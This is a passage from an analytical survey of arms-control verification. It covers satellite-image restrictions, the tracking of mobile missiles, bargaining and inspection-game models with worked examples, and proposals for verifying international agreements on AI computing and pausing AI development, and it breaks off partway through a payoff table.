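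These cases do not show how often concealment works, because outsiders know only about the attempts that somebody eventually exposed. India announced its tests, spies copied the Syrian photographs, and an invading army searched Iraq. If the photographs had stayed in Vienna and Israel had not attacked, Al Kibar might still be missing from lists of intelligence failures. Suppose observers find nine secret projects and later learn that they missed one. Their success rate appears to be 90 per cent, but if ten more projects remain secret, the true rate is 45 per cent, and nobody can calculate it. But intelligence agencies also keep many of their successes secret, which biases the public record toward failures.

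### Governments can withhold commercial images

Many of the public discoveries since 2021 have depended on American companies. US law lets the government restrict what these companies distribute for reasons of national security or foreign policy, according to an AFP report in ETV Bharat, *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026). The government can also influence them as a customer.

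In March 2025, the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images from Maxar, which Ukraine had been getting through a US government programme that shared them with allies. The suspension came a few days after the administration paused military aid and intelligence-sharing, and it ended soon after talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March. Maxar kept taking pictures of the war, but the US government had paid for the programme's images and could decide who else used them. Ukraine could still seek images from other suppliers, but it had no control over a source its forces had come to use.

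A broader restriction followed in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Planet first delayed its images of the Middle East by four days. On 9 March it lengthened the delay to 14 days, according to AsiaOne's *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images to attack American and allied personnel. On 4 April it announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, going back to 9 March, with case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest.

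Planet told customers in an email quoted by Columbia Journalism Review that the US government had asked all providers to do this "voluntarily". Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Vantor was already limiting who could order or buy pictures of parts of the region under its own rules. Both of these large American suppliers therefore restricted access without a formal order.

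In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East images, but the restoration was either partial or temporary. By November, restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), an account of a New York Times video. The House Intelligence Committee had also asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts.

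The military argument for such limits is reasonable, since a fresh picture of an air base can help an enemy aim at it. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit, doubted that the restrictions would affect the battlefield much. She told Space.com, in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that they seemed more likely to limit what the American public could learn. Iran may also have been able to get pictures from other American adversaries. Abdel-Ghani writes that early in the war, commercial images had shown more damage to American bases than the government had acknowledged, as well as strikes on civilian targets in Iran.

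Free European satellite images only partly replace sharper American ones. Researchers had built a tool that combined the two to track destruction in Gaza. Without the American images, it is harder to identify what kind of building was hit and with what weapon. The United States, Russia and China can still use their own satellites when companies stop selling images. A smaller state that relies on American suppliers to check an agreement could lose its evidence during a crisis, particularly one involving the United States. It could reduce this risk by signing contracts with companies in several countries.

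### Better sensors as a threat to nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence raises a worry similar to the one about Iran. A state deters a nuclear attack by ensuring that enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. A *counterforce* strike aims to destroy those weapons before they can be used. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making such strikes more feasible. They think the United States should improve its ability to carry them out and avoid reducing its own arsenal.

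States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, by hiding or moving them, and by having many of them. Better accuracy weakens the protection of silos. The authors' policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 200 silos, and that one warhead's failure does not affect the other's chances:

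1985: 200 × 0.91 × 0.91 = about 166 silos survive

2017: 200 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 2 silos survive

A state facing those odds has good reason to rely on submarines and truck-mounted missiles, which survive because the enemy does not know where they are. Lieber and Press think better sensors are weakening this protection too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can pass their data to commanders much faster. Press's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) restates the case and puts particular weight on computing. Software trained on many examples of how a launcher looks and moves could pick one out of a mass of other data. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute,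 also concludes that the United States and others are becoming more able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

If this is right, better monitoring could make states less willing to limit their weapons. A treaty that cuts an arsenal leaves an attacker fewer targets to destroy, while the sensors and conventional weapons that threaten those targets keep improving. Lieber and Press expect states that lag in this technology to resist further reductions.

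### Finding a launcher and keeping track of it

Critics reply that finding a mobile missile once is much easier than following it, and the missile can move while an attacking warhead is in flight. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, cites an estimate of 14 minutes for a submarine-launched warhead fired from 4,000 kilometres away. In that time, a truck carrying the missile at 40 kilometres an hour can travel more than 9 kilometres. An attacker who knew the truck's exact position at launch would still have to update the warhead's aim in flight or bombard a large area.

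Optical satellites cannot provide continuous tracking. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that darkness and cloud leave these satellites a usable view of land about 30 per cent of the time. They also checked a year of hourly weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases, and found that all four were in daylight and clear enough to photograph at the same time for only 64 of 8,760 hours, or 0.7 per cent. This matters less for arms control, because a monitor can photograph different bases on different days, while an attacker trying to prevent retaliation needs to find nearly all the weapons at once.

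Continuous tracking therefore requires radar. Some radars can pick out moving vehicles because motion changes the frequency of the echo, but a satellite's own speed changes it far more, which makes a slow truck hard to detect. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 design by the Congressional Budget Office for 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to develop and build. Even under the most optimistic assumptions, the satellites could have watched fairly fast vehicles in a given area only 40 to 67 per cent of the time. In the MIT thesis *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald (2021) simulated attacks on mobile missiles and found that tracking them would take at least 50 radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

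Cost may not protect mobile missiles for long, though. ICEYE's radar satellites cost $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each can search about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 satellites could have covered. On that measure alone, 2,100 of them would match the older design:

2,100 × $5 million to $10 million = about $10 billion to $21 billion

This figure leaves out launches, operations and data processing, but it is less than the price of the 21 large satellites. Small radars might still miss slow vehicles.

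A stronger objection is that missile crews can counter surveillance with tunnels, decoys, camouflage and jamming. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, and there were hundreds of thousands of those on Soviet roads. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that simple changes in how crews operate can already keep mobile missiles safe, and that studies which find them vulnerable assume poor operating practices. Submarines are even harder to find from orbit. Radar might detect the surface waves from a shallow, fast-moving submarine, but only if the searcher already knew where to look.

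Press answers that software will get better at detecting deception. That is plausible, but a state can save its best deceptions for a war, so an attacker cannot be sure that the software will work then. For now, the critics have the stronger technical argument about Russia and China. Chyba expects tracking to become credible first in North Korea, which has much less territory to hide in.

Lieber and Press have a stronger case about how governments will react. Chyba argues that even an imperfect tracking system would probably be destabilising, because the countries being watched might assume it was meant to support a first strike. They might plan to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, or build large numbers of decoys. Decoys would make an attack harder, but would also make the real missiles harder for a rival to count. Disguising launchers as lorries has the same drawback, since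 outside observers could not check a limit on launchers they cannot tell from ordinary traffic.

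## Bargaining models: why better monitoring does not always make agreement easier

A state that fears attack may bar rivals from its bases even when it is honoring its agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a bargaining model around this fear. They start from the puzzle that states spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, though in principle rivals could negotiate the same outcomes without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat, but a state could remove that worry by letting its rival inspect wherever it likes, and states rarely do.

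### Two states, and a choice to be open or closed

State B can arm, and state A watches B and can respond. They must divide something both want, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 in every period. At the start of a period, A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, such as invading, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. The model treats these actions alike because they are all costly and all protect A's strength.

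When A makes an offer, B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and then whether to accept. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on new weapons. If an attempt to arm succeeds within the period, A finds out at once. If it fails, B has to try again, and A may detect the failed attempt. Detection is more likely if B is open, meaning it admits inspectors, allows overflights or reports on its own activities.

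Openness can also hurt B. Inspectors may include spies who recruit sources, and overflights may show which forces are weak. If conflict breaks out while B is open, A may do better, and B worse, than if B were closed.

Without a deal, B arms whenever it can and closes its sites to keep A from learning things it could use in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that B does not do this to hide the weapons, since A already expects B to arm. Refusing to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and Coe and Vaynman think senior American officials missed this when Iraq obstructed inspections before 2003.

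### A deal that needs no access

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A gives B a larger share in return. If B stays closed, A has to rely on its own satellites, spies and intercepts. Such a deal is possible if and only if:

δ[λ + τc(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[WnB − VpB]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | what a payoff in the next period is worth, compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
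| λ | the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| τc | the chance that A detects a failed attempt while B is closed | to be found |
| S | the surplus, or what the two states together gain from the deal compared with what follows if it collapses | 2 |
| k | what one attempt to arm costs B | 0.1 |
| WnB | what B can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons | 14 |
| VpB | what B can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses | 6 |

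The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat: the chance of a stronger position, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks. A can reward B with at most the surplus S, because if it gave more, A would be better off with no deal. B loses that reward if its attempt succeeds, since the new weapons give it away, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. With the values in the table:

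Temptation: −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.66

Expected loss: 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τc) × 2 = 0.19 + 1.71τc

τc ≥ (0.66 − 0.19) ÷ 1.71 = about 0.27

A therefore needs to detect only about 27 per cent of failed attempts, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the *transparency requirement*. B will usually need several attempts, so at that rate A would have about a 70 per cent chance of catching a persistent cheater before it finished.

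The share of failed attempts that A must detect rises quickly if B gains more from cheating or can succeed sooner. If the gap between WnB and VpB were 12 instead of 8, A would have to detect about 50 per cent. If the gap stayed at 8 but B's chance of success in each period doubled to 0.2, A would have to detect about 68 per cent. If that chance exceeded roughly 0.26, even certain detection would not deter B, because B could too easily finish before A responded. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that periods are short and that B can achieve little in any one of them. A month-long training run fits that assumption if A receives evidence daily and can act on it as quickly, but not if the evidence arrives once a month.

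### A deal that needs access

Suppose A's own sensors would detect only 10 per cent of failed attempts. A closed deal is then impossible, so any deal would require B to open itself to monitoring. Coe and Vaynman show that if access revealed only whether B was arming, some level of access short of perfect would always support a deal.

When access also gives away military secrets, the deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is the same inequality as before, with τo, the chance of detection when B is open, in place of τc. The payoffs S and VpB also change if A would now punish cheating by attacking an open B. The *security requirement* is new:

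1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1−λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

WoA is what A can expect from a conflict that starts while B is open. VcB is what B can expect if it shuts the inspectors out, tries to arm and fails the first time. The 1 on the left is the current period, which the states have already divided by the time B can cheat. The right side is the value of everything the two states have to divide, now and in the future, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The inequality means that the two states' best alternatives to the deal must not add up to more than there is to share.

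To continue the example, let VcB be 6, and suppose A can expect 12 from a conflict with a closed B. Conflict then leaves the two states with 18 out of 20, and the missing 2 is the surplus that a deal would save. The security requirement becomes:

1 + 0.95 × WoA − 0.1 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 6) ≤ 20

WoA ≤ about 13.3

The deal therefore holds only if access raises A's prospects in a conflict from 12 to no more than 13.3. Above that, A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep giving B enough to stay in the deal. Even if A had no such plan when it signed, B can foresee the temptation and so refuses the access.

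How soon B reaches that limit depends on how much the inspectors learn besides compliance. Suppose that each additional 0.1 of detection moves a fixed amount of expected conflict value from B to A:

| Value moved from B to A per 0.1 of detection | Detection A needs | Detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | any level | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | up to 0.54 | yes |
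| 0.6 | 0.36 | up to 0.32 | no |

No inspection schedule will work in the bottom row. Unlimited access would catch every violation, but B could not accept it, and any access B could accept would leave A too uncertain. This is the *transparency-security trade-off*, in which information that proves compliance can also help an enemy attack or compete. The access A needs rises slightly down the table because a B weakened by openness has more to gain from new weapons.

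The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what surrounds the activity being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear bombs with a ban on making that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick, small in scale and can be done at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see much more of a country's defences to be equally confident of compliance.

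The numbers here are invented, and nobody can measure such payoffs for real states, so the model is poorly suited to predicting whether a given treaty will hold. It also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman believe that a modest rate of them would not change the results much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, since B could keep its promise and still be punished. In the main version of their model, only B can arm, though they report in the appendix that the results hold when both states can.

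### Where cheapness enters

Neither inequality includes the price of satellite images or inspectors' wages. Models of how often to inspect do include a cost for each visit, but Coe and Vaynman treat these expenses as negligible beside the costs of arming and war, and think they rarely prevent a deal. Their assumption seems fair for large powers, since weekly commercial images of 500 sites cost tens of millions of dollars a year, a tiny fraction of what those states spend on weapons.

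In this model, cheap monitoring matters only if it lets A see more without B's consent or reduces what B gives away by opening up. Commercial satellites let A see more, especially if it had no satellites before. In the example, if they raised A's unaided chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.3, A could have a deal without inspectors. Similarly, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. But as Al Kibar showed, more satellite images of a building's roof may do little to improve detection.

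Cheap commercial images can also make inspections less risky. Jane Vaynman points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that a host loses less by admitting inspectors to a base if anyone can already buy a picture of it. The images also help with enforcement. A government that accuses a rival on the basis of secret intelligence must either ask others to trust it or reveal what its satellites can do. With commercial images, it can show evidence without revealing those capabilities.

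The model leaves out the effect that better sensors may have on the military balance, which Lieber and Press fear in the case of mobile missiles. This effect could arise even though, as Vaynman rightly argues, using satellites to check a treaty creates no new danger for the monitored state, because the satellites would be watching anyway. Suppose new sensors lower B's prospects in a conflict by 1 and raise A's by 1, while B's prospects with new weapons stay at 14. B now has more reason to arm, and the detection A needs for a closed deal rises from 0.27 to 0.33. The sensors help only if they improve detection by more than this increase.

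### Control over what the monitor learns

Vaynman's 2021 article assesses a new monitoring technology by three factors: how much it can show without the other side's consent, concealment, and *demonstrable control*, which concerns the information that cooperative monitoring collects.

Her example of poor control is a human inspector. The host can decide where inspectors go and how long they stay, but can't stop them from looking around or check afterwards what they remember. With a fixed camera, the two sides can agree on the direction and resolution. The host also needs proof that the equipment collects only what the agreement allows, and providing that proof may require the monitoring state to explain how its best sensors work. An older, well-understood instrument may therefore be easier to agree on than a more capable one.

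Concealment can help or hinder a deal. If B becomes better at hiding violations, A needs more access. If B becomes better at hiding secrets unrelated to the agreement, it can admit inspectors more safely. Vaynman expects that most new methods of concealment will have both effects, and that it will be hard to tell which is larger.

She concludes that small satellites make agreements more likely because they work from outside the target's territory. Drones also help when a state uses them without consent, though the target may shoot them down. They are less promising as an agreed inspection tool, because a drone can easily leave its permitted path and the host can't be sure what it recorded.

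Vaynman concludes that AI makes agreements less likely overall, even though it can search satellite images far faster than people can. Before AI, a host roughly knew what it needed to hide. Now a harmless-looking detail may reveal a secret once software combines it with other data, and the host can't easily tell which details are dangerous. The monitor could explain its software, but it considers the software secret too, and even the designers of a neural network cannot fully explain its results. Vaynman also thought in 2021 that image-recognition systems were easy to fool, for example with markings that make a tank look like a delivery truck. Image recognition has improved since then, which makes it more useful for monitoring but also gives the host more reason to worry.

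### Silos, biotechnology and AI computing

The technology being inspected matters as well as the monitoring tools. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) classifies technologies on two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on whether the two look different, are developed differently and appear in different places, and on how quickly a state can convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to spread furthest.

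In terms of the bargaining model, low distinguishability makes violations harder to detect, so A needs more access. High integration makes each inspection reveal more about other things, so B can allow less access. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

They tested this on 24 weapons technologies, dividing some into separate periods to give 29 episodes. By their coding, 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one moderately supported it and five were neutral. This is a good record, but the same researchers devised the scales and scored the cases. Only two episodes fell into the most favourable category, where military uses are easy to tell apart from civilian ones and integration is low. These were long-range rockets after 1970 and space technology before 1970.

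Long-range rockets were not always in that category. In 1962, American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change did more than better satellites to help observers tell the two apart, whereas Coe and Vaynman emphasise the satellites when they explain SALT I. The two explanations are compatible, since satellites are more useful when there is a visible difference to photograph.

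| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Prospects for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | High: a silo looks unlike a space launch pad | Low: the missiles have few uses | Good |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Low: the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon | Low in armed forces, high in industry | Poor |
| Large AI computing clusters | High for the building and its power supply, low for the work inside | High: one cluster may do commercial, intelligence and military work | Disputed |

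Biotechnology has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, but states have never agreed on how to verify compliance with it. Daley notes that ordinary political disputes, including those over export controls and commercial secrets, contributed to that failure.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because they expect the difference between military and civilian systems to lie deep in the software, and AI to spread through so many activities that states will not let rivals examine it. This is a forecast in their conclusion rather than a result from the 29 episodes, which exclude components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what they possess. Observers could then look for the effects of an action, but they would learn of a violation only after the damage.

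The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, is sceptical for a similar reason. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, so methods for counting and capping weapons don't fit it, and that the real competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. It also argues that China is behind in models and hardware and would gain from slowing everyone else.

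Daley places large-scale AI computing between silos and biotechnology. This is more convincing for the agreement he proposes than for AI in general, because the agreement covers only large training runs, which need large physical sites. Computing is also on the sceptics' own list of inputs. The objection about integration is harder to answer. States could reduce the overlap between military and civilian work by training large models at separate sites, much as they once moved missiles away from space launch pads. Building a fully verifiable data centre, as the Institute for Progress recommends, would be one way to find out whether this is practical.

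Daley's agreement also assumes that both sides want warning of each other's runs. He thinks this plausible if neither expects a small lead in AI to become permanent. If a lead could bring lasting dominance, the state in front would have little reason to take part. In the bargaining model, such a lead corresponds to a very large WnB, so A needs far better detection.

### How better analysis can increase doubt

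A monitor checking whether a training run stayed below a compute threshold might ask for chip inventories, records of how heavily the chips were used, and details of how they are connected. According to Daley, the same records could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

With better analysis, a monitor can learn more from each record. Even a series of totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst who combines these with electricity use, satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers may be able to estimate when the next model will be ready. The monitor can also store the data and reanalyze it with better software, so the host has to guess what a rival will be able to infer years later.

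Daley argues that this can start a feedback loop. The host fears what its rival might infer, so it supplies less data. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand a stricter standard. Meeting the standard requires more access, which makes the host more afraid. In the bargaining model, A comes to need more detection while B can safely allow less.

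The political step in this argument has a precedent in the debate over a complete nuclear test ban. A state can muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, but nobody could be sure how well this would work in practice. Opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard the deception would be. As in the 1963 dispute over the number of inspections, the science did not settle how much risk to accept.

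Better analysis need not have this effect, though, because it also lets the monitor detect cheating from less data. Suppose new software doubles what A can learn about B's secrets from a given record, but also doubles A's chance of detecting a violation from it. B then gives away the same amount per 0.1 of detection probability, so the prospects for a deal do not change. The loop occurs only if secrets leak faster than detection improves, or if the host believes they will. Daley gives no measurements of either rate, and no agreement on training runs exists yet that could supply them. But the host's belief may be enough, because the host cannot observe what a rival's software has inferred and will tend to plan for the worst.

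### Whether filtering can break the loop

Daley's main remedy is *filterability*. A filterable channel reveals whether a state is complying and provably little else. The equipment and rules would keep the host's secrets out of what inspectors learn, so the host would not have to rely only on their promises to ignore what they see. The host could also check what the monitor had collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at Votkinsk was an early attempt at this, designed to identify banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones.

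A good filter would address the host's fear of revealing too much, and it would not have to be perfect. In the example, halving the value that B loses per 0.1 of detection, from 0.6 to 0.3, makes a previously impossible deal possible.

But no filter can stop every leak. Vaynman observes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that the trade-off is unavoidable when the fact that proves compliance is the secret, such as the location of a base. Daley's agreement has this problem, because a state that declares a large training run in advance tells its rival that a powerful model may be coming. That warning is the purpose of the agreement, so the state would have to accept the loss. A filter also cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining its answer with what they learn from satellites or spies.

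Filtering may even add to the monitor's doubt. If a device reports that a run has broken the rules, the monitor will want to know whether the device is faulty, but the filter has removed most of the information that could show this. Extra intelligence settled the dispute over the unfamiliar Soviet shafts. Daley would sensibly allow inspectors to request managed access when the evidence suggests a violation, but this brings back some of the exposure the filter was meant to prevent.

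A filter also leaves open how much doubt is acceptable. Daley therefore proposes that a panel trusted by both sides also test possible methods of evasion, using assumptions agreed beforehand, and publish its conclusions without revealing the methods. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close. He expects these measures to slow the loop rather than end it.

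It is still uncertain whether engineers can build such filters for AI computing. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is hopeful that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Cankaya has published a draft design for rival states, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, and asked experts to find its faults. Daley cites research that reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but concedes that this does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile government, which would have years to study the output and compare it with intelligence from every other source.

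## Detection models: how likely and how early cheating must be caught

In the example from Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, state A could deter state B while detecting only about 27 per cent of B's failed attempts to arm. Simpler models, called *inspection games*, show why such a low detection rate can be enough. In these games, an inspector checks whether a state obeys a rule it might gain from breaking. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies of them in the early 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the state to obey.

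### When a chance of detection deters

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspectors on public transport in Munich. If the fine for travelling without a ticket is 20 times the fare, inspectors need to check only one passenger in 20 to make fare dodging cost as much, on average, as buying a ticket.

The same reasoning applies to a treaty. Let *d* be what a state gains from a violation that nobody detects, *b* what it loses if the inspector catches it, and *p* the chance of detection, with gains and losses measured against compliance. Cheating is a bad bet if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

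p × b > (1 − p) × d, which means p > d ÷ (b + d)

If the gain is 7 and the loss is 15, the inspector needs a detection chance above 7 ÷ 22, or about 32 per cent. This threshold rises to 50 per cent if the loss is only 7, and falls to 9 per cent if the loss is 70. A harsher response can therefore make up for poor sensors, provided the state believes the response will come.

False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, because a state that expects false accusations gains less from complying. Suppose an honest state has a 20 per cent chance of being falsely accused, and a false accusation would lower its payoff by 10. Its expected payoff from complying falls by 2, so the chance of detection must now exceed 9 ÷ 22, or about 41 per cent.

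Avenhaus shows that false alarms also reduce the inspector's incentive to inspect. An inspector who is sure that the state complies gets nothing from checking except an occasional false alarm, and so has a reason to stop. But stopping would give the state a reason to cheat. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to credibly announce an inspection policy in advance. Satellites should make the announcement easier to believe, because governments run them anyway.

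### Adding up weak sensors

Cheap monitoring often means having several mediocre sources instead of one excellent one. Suppose that three methods each have a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, and that one method's failure has no bearing on whether the others fail:

Chance that all three miss: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

Chance that at least one finds the site: 1 − 0.216 = about 78 per cent

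Each extra method helps less than the one before it. The second raises the total by 24 percentage points and the third by 14. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* models an inspector watching two states and concludes that, with such diminishing returns, the inspector should spread its effort over both. If a small effort would detect almost nothing, the inspector does better to concentrate on one state chosen at random.

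The 78 per cent depends on the methods failing independently, which they may not do. Suppose that half of all hidden sites are deep underground, where none of the three methods works, and that each method finds 80 per cent of the rest. Each still finds 40 per cent of sites overall, but together they find far fewer than before:

0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = about 50 per cent

More sensors of the same sort could never raise this above 50 per cent, and a government that knows about the weakness will always build underground, where the chance of finding its site is zero. Extra sources are most valuable if they have different weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some ways of finding data centres would struggle with a site that was underwater or otherwise well hidden. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip don't depend on anyone seeing the building,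 and the paper suggests they could expose illicit AI development even if a state split the work among fairly small sites.

Outsiders can't reliably estimate the inputs to these models for real governments. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI agreements, notes that public information reveals little about what intelligence agencies achieve by combining all their methods.

### One hidden site among 10,000

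A sensor that rarely raises a false alarm can still produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could house a secret project, and one of them does. The monitor's software flags the real site with 95 per cent probability and each innocent site with 1 per cent probability:

Expected true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Expected false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100

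Chance that a flagged site is the real one: 0.95 ÷ 100.94 = about 0.9 per cent

A government that accused its rival over any one of these sites would almost certainly be wrong. Having several sensors makes this better or worse depending on how the monitor combines them. Take the three independent methods again, and suppose that each also has a 1 per cent chance of flagging an innocent site:

| A site counts as suspicious if | Chance of flagging the real site | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged site is the real one |
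|---|---|---|---|
| any one method flags it | 78% | 297 | 0.3% |
| at least two methods flag it | 35% | 3 | 11% |
| all three methods flag it | 6% | 0.01 | 86% |

The monitor must choose how to balance missed violations against false alarms. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) studies the same choice for a treaty that caps the size of underground nuclear tests, as the 150-kiloton limit then in force did. Remote measurements are imprecise, so a permitted test can appear to exceed the limit and a forbidden one can appear to fall within it. If the monitor objects only to readings well above 150 kilotons, it will seldom accuse a compliant state, but it will miss some violations.

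For this reason a detection rate means little by itself. O'Neill (1991) points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that a monitor could achieve a perfect rate by declaring a violation every time. He was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification systems that left no doubt about Soviet compliance. In one of his examples, the monitor replaces an indicator that flags 30 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of honest behaviour with one that flags 76 per cent and 10 per cent. The chance that the rival cheats drops from 53 to 12 per cent. Yet when the new indicator flags a violation, the chance that the rival has cheated is only 50 per cent, compared with 63 per cent under the old one, because violations are now so rare that a larger share of the alarms are false.

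### Why follow-up access matters

Further tests can separate the real site from the false alarms. In the example with 10,000 buildings, the first test leaves about 101 suspects. A second test of the same quality would leave, on average, about 0.90 true alarms and 1.0 false alarms, so a site that fails both tests has a 47 per cent chance of being the real one. A third test would raise that to about 99 per cent. The overall chance of finding the site falls only from 95 per cent with one test to 86 per cent with three.

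These figures assume that the tests are independent. A second photograph of the same roof will usually lead to the same mistake as the first, so the monitor needs a different kind of evidence, often from a visit. O'Neill's example is a seismic network backed by a right to drill for radioactivity wherever the network registers a suspicious tremor. Drilling would almost eliminate false alarms, though the network could still miss some explosions.

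*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes a system for finding nuclear warheads on satellites, with a second check built in. If the first measurement is suspicious, an inspection spacecraft moves closer or uses a higher radiation dose. The designers can tolerate false alarms in the first measurement because each one leads only to another measurement. Some targets are much harder to inspect than others. In one case, 0.8 per cent of them would take up 16 per cent of the effort, and the paper recommends inspecting those by other means.

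Inspectors can visit a site only if the host agrees. A large power can easily afford to inspect all 101 sites, which would cost about $6 million to $29 million in today's money at the Congressional Budget Office's 1990 rates. But at the three inspections a year that Khrushchev offered in 1963, the visits would take more than 33 years. Nearly all the sites would be innocent, and any visit might reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty. Cheap sensors that produce many weak suspicions can therefore increase the demand for access, unless other remote evidence clears most of the sites first.

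### Catching a violation in time

Detection also has to come early enough to limit what a state gains by cheating. Avenhaus considers a facility where an inspection at the end of each year is certain to reveal any violation. The state's gain grows steadily as the violation continues, so the penalty has to outweigh a full year's gain to deter cheating. Adding an equally reliable inspection halfway through the year would limit any violation to six months and halve the penalty needed.

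If the extra inspection catches only half of violations, it should come earlier, after four months. A state that cheats from the start then has an even chance of getting four months' gain or twelve:

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 months' gain on average

A state that waits until the inspectors have left gets the remaining eight months, so neither plan is better. To deter cheating, the penalty has to outweigh eight months' gain. Frequent cheap monitoring does much better if it is reliable. A perfect weekly check would limit a cheater's gain to one week.

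Some violations, however, yield most of their gain at the end, when a weapon works or a model is finished. *Timely inspection and deterrence* therefore adds a "critical time" to the inspection game. This is the longest that detection can be delayed and still serve the agreement's purpose, and it is close to the response window.

### An agreement to pause AI development

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) centres on a response window. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted a test for proposals such as Plan A, in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes a five-year pause in AI development by the United States and China. In his main example, two countries agree to stop improving their most advanced AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The leader starts six months ahead of the follower.

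Either country may secretly resume development. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the two race. Otherwise, the cheater keeps its advantage. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling advanced AI, and the countries share control equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. He sets the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

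| Symbol | What happens | Calculation | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | It advances secretly and the other never responds in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C | Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
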